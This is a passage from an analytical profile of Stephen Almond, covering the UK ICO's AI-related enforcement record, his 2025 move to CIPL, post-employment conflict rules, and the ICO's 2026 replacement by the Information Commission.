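Counts of the ICO's fines for 2023/24 differ slightly. Erdos counts three UK GDPR fines, the Open Rights Group counts four on private organisations alone, and Inforrm (2024), a media law blog, found only two data protection penalties in the ICO's online database. All are tiny numbers for a regulator with about 1,000 staff, so the criticism does not depend on which is right. However, counting fines misses cases like Snap's, in which the threat of an order changed a company's conduct. The fall in investigations is therefore more worrying than the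 fall in fines, because the ICO can hardly negotiate over problems it has not investigated.

The dispute continued after Almond left the ICO. In June 2026, the Good Law Project announced a joint challenge with the Open Rights Group in *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints*, citing nearly 40,000 complaints and two fines in the previous year.

This criticism is directed at the institution and does not mention Almond. Erdos blames the ICO's internal culture, weak accountability and the Commissioner, who had said in November 2024 that issuing large fines, or many fines, was not the best way to have an impact. Most of the figures cover ordinary data breaches and complaints, and nothing shows that Almond managed that work. The figures are still relevant to the approach he represented in public, because the effect of his warnings about fines and "the full range of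 our enforcement powers" depended on how far companies believed the ICO would use them.

The ICO argues that it "combines proactive engagement and regulatory enforcement", according to an interview in Innovation News Network's *The UK's AI landscape*. The best evidence for engagement is its speed. LinkedIn's suspension became public two days after the company's new policy took effect, whereas the Snap investigation took eleven months and ended without an order. Guidance can also reach thousands of firms that the ICO will never have time to investigate. But outsiders cannot judge a private negotiation. The ICO refused to tell the Open Rights Group what it had discussed with Meta, and because it made no ruling, nobody could appeal against its legal reasoning or rely on that reasoning in another case.

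### "Major product changes"

Almond's profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals says he led interventions on AI, advertising technology, children's privacy and emerging technologies that "drove major product changes by global technology firms". The fingerprinting case does not support the claim about advertising, because there is no sign that Google changed anything. On children's privacy, SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes changes that social media and video platforms made to children's accounts with the ICO's support, but does not connect them with Almond.

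The AI cases support a more modest claim. Snap rewrote its assessment and changed a notice, but kept the chatbot. Meta delayed its training by three months and made objecting easier, then went ahead, still requiring users to opt out. "Major" seems too strong for either. LinkedIn is a better example, since it stopped training generative AI on UK users' data for about a year. But the public evidence of Almond's part is a statement announcing the result, which does not show who at the ICO persuaded LinkedIn to stop.

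## When did he leave the ICO, and what has he done since?

Almond most likely left the ICO in September 2025. On 17 July, CIPL announced that he would join it in September as Vice President of Policy and Consulting, "upon the conclusion of his role" at the ICO. The same day, the legal news service MLex also reported that he would leave in September (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK privacy regulator sees second senior exit with Almond departing in September*).

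His successor, William Malcolm, worked on privacy and regulation at Google. Figueiredo reported on 27 August that Malcolm was due to start on 26 August. If both men kept to the announced dates, they overlapped by at least a few days, perhaps for a handover. Almond's last working day is not on the public record.

One news digest confused Almond with Stephen Bonner, the Deputy Commissioner for Regulatory Supervision, and reported that Almond was stepping down on 17 July, with two colleagues covering his job. The mistake is understandable because the two shared a first name and most of a job title, and CIPL made its announcement on the day Bonner left. In its 2024/25 annual report, the ICO says that Bonner left on 17 July and that Tim Capel and Ian Hulme would share his job for about six months. The ICO's *Management Board governance arrangements* (2026) confirms that Bonner left that month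 and that an interim appointment filled the job.

The annual report lists Malcolm's arrival among the expected changes to the Executive Team, but not Almond's departure. Its wording may have changed since July 2025, because the copy on the ICO's website is version 4.1. Figueiredo wrote on 17 July that the report had contained no sign of "further board changes" beyond Bonner's. Either the ICO added the line about Malcolm later, or she was writing only about the Management Board, which Almond never joined.

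### CIPL and the job

Hunton Andrews Kurth and a group of companies founded CIPL in 2001, and it now has more than 85 member companies. The members and the firm presumably fund it, but the announcement of Almond's appointment includes no funding figures or member names.

CIPL publishes papers, answers government consultations and runs events where its members meet regulators. According to CIPL's *A Year in Review* (2025), these events let members "engage closely with key policymakers" and "gain early insight". Some take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In 2025 CIPL responded to consultations in India, Brazil, Canada and Australia, among other places. It argued for AI rules that are proportionate and "innovation-friendly" rather than "overly prescriptive".

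Almond works from the firm's London office, where he develops CIPL's policy positions on privacy, cybersecurity, AI and other new technologies and leads its consulting for companies and public bodies. In the announcement, he said he was excited about "spearheading governance that keeps pace with innovation, works for business and upholds people's rights". Keeping governance in step with innovation had been an aim of his work since the 2019 White Paper.

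CIPL's staff page also describes him as the ICO's former "sponsor" for the DRCF, the regulators' joint forum, which fits with the DRCF review he took to the Management Board in 2023.

According to the same page, POLITICO named him one of the "14 People Who Matter in UK AI Policy", and Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, named him one of the "World's 50 Most Influential People Navigating Disruption". CIPL gives no date or link for either list, and neither original is easy to find. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) repeats both claims in its profile of him, but speakers usually supply such profiles themselves, so for now both claims depend on CIPL's account.

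### Rules on later employment

The ICO controlled its executives' outside ties much more tightly while they were in post than when they left. The ICO's *Conflicts of interests policy for senior leaders* (2025), approved five months before Almond's move became public, divides organisations into three categories:

- Category A is the most sensitive. It includes organisations that the ICO or a foreign data protection authority has recently acted against, and those that could gain a significant market advantage from a tie to an ICO executive.
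- Category B is every other organisation that must pay the data protection fee, which most organisations using personal data owe.
- Category C is everyone else.

While at the ICO, an executive could not normally work for a category A organisation or own shares in it worth £25,000 or more. But an executive who had resigned to join one only had to declare this when it became relevant, such as at the start of a meeting. Colleagues could then let the person take part as usual, keep them out of the decision or ask them to leave the room. The policy sets no waiting period between leaving the ICO and starting a new job.

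CIPL's category is unclear. As part of a large law firm, it almost certainly belonged in at least category B, but the policy gives no guidance on think tanks whose members the ICO regulates. If CIPL was in category B, the policy's examples of what executives must declare do not include a move like Almond's, although executives were also told to watch for conflicts until after they had left. No source reports how the ICO handled this.

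Malcolm's case is clearer because the policy gives "a large, multinational technology company" as an example of category A. An executive who had worked for such a company in the six months before joining the ICO had to declare that job whenever it became relevant. Malcolm came from Google, so he would have had to declare it when the ICO discussed Google.

Civil servants who leave a government department face stricter controls under the Business Appointment Rules. They may need permission before taking an outside job, and the government can impose conditions such as a waiting period. These rules probably did not cover Almond, because the ICO was a public body outside the Civil Service. The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024) tells such bodies to set up their own processes for handling outside interests. His contract may have included other restrictions,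 but it is not public.

There is no known published criticism of either move. The comments on Almond's move came from his new colleagues, including CIPL's president, Bojana Bellamy, who called him "an ideal fit".

### His work since September 2025

Little of Almond's work at CIPL is public. His only known statement from his first months there is a short paragraph in CIPL's review of 2025, in which he praises CIPL's work and its "growing team" but takes no position on any policy.

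He has appeared at conferences, though perhaps less often than the listings suggest. According to his IAPP profile, he moderated a panel at its 2025 European congress on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees, and their effects on children. The profile also lists him as a speaker on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, at a London conference in February 2026. But the agenda, the IAPP's *Agentic AI* (2026), names Bellamy as CIPL's speaker, and the IAPP slides for the session list her and not Almond. She probably took his place, and the IAPP never corrected his profile.

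The session drew on CIPL's November 2025 paper, *Agentic AI: Fostering Responsible and Beneficial Development and Adoption*, which covers ways to reduce the new risks from agents and how companies could use agents for their own privacy and security compliance. A month earlier, CIPL had published a paper on designing regulatory sandboxes, a subject Almond covered in his World Economic Forum toolkit. Both papers match his experience, and he may well have contributed, but CIPL's review doesn't list authors for either.

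It is therefore hard to tell whether his views have changed, though CIPL's emphasis differs from his as a regulator. In December 2024 he was publicly telling AI developers to be more open about their training data. In December 2025 CIPL published guidance on when and how developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI. Another CIPL paper that month proposed ways to follow data minimisation, the rule against using more personal data than a task requires, "without undermining the data needs that underpin model development".

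These positions do not directly contradict each other, since the ICO had also accepted that developers could sometimes rely on legitimate interests. CIPL describes its flexible reading of data protection principles as a "long-held message", so it did not get the idea from Almond. He has mostly spoken for his employer at both organisations, so the move would explain the difference in emphasis even if his own views had not changed.

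### The ICO under his successor

Malcolm inherited similar problems and has described them in similar terms. Privacy Laws & Business' *A fresh forward look from the ICO* is an account by its publisher, Stewart Dresner, of a small meeting at the ICO in February 2026. It reports that Malcolm wanted to build trust in AI and "debunk AI myths". He said organisations should complete a data protection impact assessment before launching products such as smart glasses, the duty at issue in the Snap case. He also thought the ICO needed to explain its interventions better. Doing so would answer part of the Open Rights Group's complaint about the private talks with Meta.

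The ICO has since taken a more formal approach to some AI products. *The ICO at a turning point*, an analysis by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues at the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a shift in 2025/26 from guidance on AI towards "active regulatory scrutiny". Its main example is an investigation into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The ICO is examining whether Grok uses personal data lawfully and has adequate safeguards against harmful output based on that data. The ICO also audited the use of automated decisions in central government and recruitment.

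Fines also rose. Bishop and colleagues count eight under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, up from two the year before. The eight totalled £32.4 million, almost nine-tenths of it from Reddit and Capita. The six fines the lawyers describe were for poor security or failures over children's data, so these fines are weak evidence of how the ICO now enforces the law on AI. The lawyers also warn that the rise may only reflect several investigations ending in the same year.

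The change should not be credited to Almond's departure, because the reporting year began in April 2025, about five months before he left the ICO, and investigations often take longer than five months. Meanwhile, the complaints backlog got worse. The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the previous year's total, and responded to only 27.4% within 90 days.

### The end of the ICO

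Two larger changes followed in 2026. Neither has any known connection with Almond.

The first was the resignation of John Edwards, the Information Commissioner. According to the ICO's timeline, he stepped back on 26 February 2026 to allow an independent workplace investigation into him. On 10 June the ICO announced that the investigation had found a case to answer, and Paul Arnold, by then its Chief Executive, temporarily took over the powers reserved to the Commissioner. The ICO (2026) confirmed on 19 June that Edwards had resigned.

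The ICO said Edwards's behaviour had fallen short of what it expected from a public official (Muncaster, 2026, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*). Liz Kendall, then the responsible minister, wrote that she had seen evidence of "vulgar and highly sexualized language" in his dealings with staff. Edwards accepted that some of his attempts at humour had been inappropriate and caused offence.

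The second change had been planned since before Almond left. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provided for a new body, the Information Commission, to replace the ICO. In its 2024/25 annual report, the ICO expected the changes to take full effect from 1 April 2026, with Edwards as the first chair. The government appointed seven non-executive members in July (Markson, 2026, *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs*). The Commission took over on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*). Arnold leads it as interim Chief Executive, and the government was still looking for a chair at the handover.

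The regulator's powers and duties stayed the same, but its members now share responsibility for decisions that the law used to give to the Commissioner alone. In July, a new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the culture department, DCMS, took over as the regulator's sponsor.

On 26 November, the government launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, led by the barrister Karon Monaghan. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) explains that the earlier investigation had considered only one person's conduct, while this review will cover the whole organisation. Monaghan will invite current and former staff to contribute and expects to report in early 2027.
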